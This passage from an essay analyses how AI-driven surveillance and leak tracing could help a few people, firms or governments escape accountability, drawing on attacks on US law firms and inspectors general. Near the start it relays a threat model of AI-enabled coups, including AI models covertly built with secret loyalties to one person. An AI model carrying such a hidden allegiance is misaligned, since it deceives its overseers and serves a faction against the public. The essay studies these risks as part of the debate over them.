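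In the example above, 200 people with a 1% chance each of reporting gave an 87% chance of exposure. If software lets five people do the same work, the chance of exposure falls to 5%, even if those five are no more afraid of reporting than before. Automation could therefore do more than leak tracing to keep a secret. It also makes leak tracing easier, because five suspects are much easier to investigate than 200.

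In an interview with Wiblin (2025) about AI-enabled coups, the researcher Tom Davidson describes three ways a few people could take control. A group could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or elected leaders could use AI to dismantle the checks on them. Davidson also worries about secret loyalties, where developers covertly build AI systems to serve a particular person.

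Being able to identify people easily matters most to elected leaders who are dismantling checks, because they have to do it while courts and newspapers are still working. In the other two cases, an AI model with a secret loyalty and an armed force that obeys only one group, it would mainly protect the plot from exposure beforehand. An engineer who discovered a secret loyalty in an AI model might be one of only a few people able to expose it, and leak tracing would make doing so riskier. Once a group controls an armed force that obeys only its orders, exposing the group in a newspaper may achieve little.

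In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress*, Schneier and Penney worry about a slower process that doesn't require a plot. They argue that social norms change partly because some people break the rules and others see that no harm follows. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once illegal and widely condemned, then became accepted, and later legal. If AI had been used to detect and punish every violation, fewer people would have shown that the rules could change.

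Schneier and Penney may be right about the danger of conformity, but a society can be conformist without a few people controlling it, because majorities can enforce conformity on their own. Conformity would help whoever already holds power, since fewer people would propose alternatives, but it would not determine who holds it. The evidence that surveillance slowly makes a society more conformist is also thin. The Swiss experiment found small effects over six weeks, and about the closest thing to a measurement over decades is the lower political interest in heavily watched parts of East Germany.

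### Levers that need no surveillance

A sceptic can reply that governments have simpler ways to weaken the institutions that check them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies from within. In September a federal judge found that the dismissals had broken the law but did not reinstate the officials who had sued. The administration also planned to lay off about half of the remaining staff at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects bank customers. An appeals court declined to let the plan go ahead immediately and sent it to another judge to review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

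These measures work however brave the witnesses are. A regulator with no investigators cannot follow up a tip.

The best evidence on a direct threat comes from law firms. In March and April 2025 Trump issued executive orders against firms that had represented his opponents or causes he disliked. The orders barred some lawyers from federal buildings and put their clients' government contracts at risk. Nine firms made deals with him, promising nearly $1 billion in free legal work for causes his administration supported. Four firms sued and won.

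Reuters (2025) measured the effect by searching federal court records for lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn unlawful agency decisions. The 50 largest law firms by revenue represented plaintiffs in almost 9% of 3,400 such cases in Trump's first term, but in only about 3% of 865 in roughly the first six months of his second. In immigration cases, the 100 largest firms' share fell from 2.5% to 0.6%.

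Large firms' share of cases fell more sharply than the number they took part in. They took part in roughly 300 cases over the first four-year term, or about 38 every six months, compared with about 26 in the first six months of the second, a fall of around a third. Meanwhile, the total number of lawsuits per month doubled because the administration was doing more that people wanted to challenge, so people needed far more help while large firms were doing somewhat less.

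Fear of the orders was only part of the explanation. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Is Standing Down*, the consultant Peter Zeughauser says the firms that made deals had also given in to their highest-earning partners and to Trump supporters among their biggest clients. ProPublica describes a firm that was helping a police-accountability group prepare a lawsuit against a city's police force. The firm stopped joining the planning calls as soon as Trump won the election in November 2024, months before he issued any of the orders. It may already have feared retaliation, or its partners may have lost interest in such cases.

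Still, this is a large and rapid change, and the government did not need AI to achieve it. Courts struck down the orders against the four firms that sued, but that did little to reassure the others. Steven Banks, who ran the free legal programme at Paul Weiss, one of the nine firms, told Reuters that the president's actions were "accomplishing their goal" whatever the courts decided. By contrast, the effects of surveillance on speech in most democracies are much smaller and harder to detect.

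#### Lawyers who help in secret

Direct threats work best on people and firms whose names the government already knows. Some of the frightened law firms tried to keep their names hidden. At least three agreed to do research for DC Appleseed, a Washington advocacy group, only if it promised not to disclose their help without written consent. Vanessa Batters-Thompson, the group's director, had reviewed at least 1,000 such agreements over 15 years and had never seen that condition. An advocate in Law360's *BigLaw Shying Away From Some Pro Bono Work 'Out Of Fear'* said she could still find lawyers to do research behind the scenes, but that many did not want their names on court filings.

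Easier identification would threaten this kind of help. Reuters used the email addresses on public records to identify the firms that still went to court, and the government can do the same. This method cannot identify firms that help in secret, but emails between a firm and an advocacy group could reveal them. The sceptic is right that open threats have done more than surveillance so far. But threats push critics to act in secret, and identification makes secrecy less safe, so a government that makes open threats also gains more from surveillance than one that does not.

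### How well institutions adapt

Smaller law firms have replaced some of the large ones in cases against the Trump administration. By 2026 they had an outsize role in these cases, partly because they feared retaliation less, according to Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'*. A firm that does not depend on clients with government contracts has less to lose from retaliation.

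Smaller law firms have limited capacity. beSpacific's *Nation's biggest law firms back off from challenging Trump policies*, which draws on a Washington Post analysis of nearly 400 lawsuits from January to mid-September 2025, reports that some smaller firms turned clients away because their lawyers were exhausted. One was Brown, Goldstein & Levy, a Baltimore firm of about 20 lawyers, where partner Eve Hill said, "They beg us." Leading American firms did about five million hours of free legal work in 2024, equivalent to 2,500 lawyers working full time for a year. Only some of that work involved suing the government, but small firms could replace only a fraction of it.

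Fear has not fully silenced the large firms either. Milbank and Skadden, which both made deals, have since joined lawsuits against the administration over tariffs and a visa. ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?* reports that some settling firms seemed reluctant to take on conservative causes. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump’s Demands Ended up Losing* (2026) argues that firms lost partners and clients by giving in, which could make the next firm more willing to fight. But more than a year after the orders, Masnick (2026) wrote that the large firms were still mostly missing from these cases.

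*Trump's Campaign Against Big Law Isn't Over* (Brown, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the government seemed ready to drop its appeals against the four firms' victories, then changed its mind after press coverage. Susman Godfrey, one of the four firms, also represents the American Bar Association in a separate challenge to the orders. The Justice Department has asked the judge to disqualify Susman Godfrey from that case because its lawyers might have to testify, according to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*.

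Other institutions may find it harder to adapt than the legal profession has. If one lawyer refuses a case, another can argue it from the same documents, but a newspaper cannot hire a replacement for an engineer who saw altered test results and stays silent. Deterrence therefore does the most lasting damage where only a few people have the evidence.

### When firms could gain lasting power

A company that silences its critics can hide a fraud, avoid a fine or sell a dangerous product for longer. These harms can be serious, but they do not concentrate power as long as rivals, governments and courts can still act against the company. The company cannot arrest anyone, and an employee it dismisses can usually work elsewhere. Madison Square Garden has used face recognition to bar thousands of lawyers, but only from its own venues.

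The danger grows in some circumstances:

- Few people know what the company is doing, and software has replaced many of the employees who might have found out.
- The company holds the evidence that its regulators rely on, as Meta did when Japanese officials used its database to look for scam ads.
- People cannot avoid the company, because it runs the only hospital in a region or a platform that nearly everyone uses.
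- The government depends on the company, or shares its interest in keeping something quiet.

A powerful AI developer could meet all of these conditions. It would already have the models needed to search its own staff's messages, and governments might buy too much from it to punish it severely. This possibility follows from the conditions, but nobody has shown that any developer has gained lasting power this way.

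Companies also matter because of the data they collect. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian describes a "surveillance ratchet" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*. AI needs data to make predictions, the predictions make the data more valuable, and companies then collect and sell more of it. A government that later wants to identify its critics may find that advertisers and app makers have already collected most of the data it needs.

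### When states could gain lasting power

Unlike a company, a government can arrest people, change the law, compel others to hand over records, and pressure several institutions at once. The last matters particularly because institutions protect one another, which is why Montesinos had to bribe Peru's television channels as well as its judges.

An elected government only needs to hide its wrongdoing until it has changed the rules enough that exposure no longer matters. Suppose a plan to rig an election has a 20% chance of being exposed each year. The chance that it stays secret for a four-year term is 41%. If fear of surveillance cuts the yearly chance of exposure to 10%, the chance of secrecy rises to 66%. By the end of the term, the government may control the courts that would have judged the evidence.

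Surveillance systems do not automatically keep the same people in charge. If the opposition wins an election, it inherits the cameras and databases. Venkatasubramanian argues that the desire to use them is bipartisan. The tools would then strengthen whoever holds office, which is dangerous for critics of every government, but they would concentrate power only if those in office used them to stay there permanently.

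This route to concentrated power is most dangerous in a country where four conditions hold at once. Punishment is severe or needs only an official's decision, as with deportation or a cancelled visa. The agencies that identify people answer to those who want these people punished. The legislature does not object, and one party has influence over most of the press. Without these conditions, a government that frightens some witnesses can still be exposed and removed in other ways.

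Whether the government obeys its courts may matter most, because whistleblowers, reporters and law firms all turn to judges when it retaliates against them. American judges have so far blocked the orders against the four law firms and the broad demand for reporters' LinkedIn records. But immigration officers reportedly kept arresting people at New York courts after a judge banned it. A government that can ignore such rulings can punish critics it has already identified. Easier identification would help it reach those who have relied on staying anonymous.
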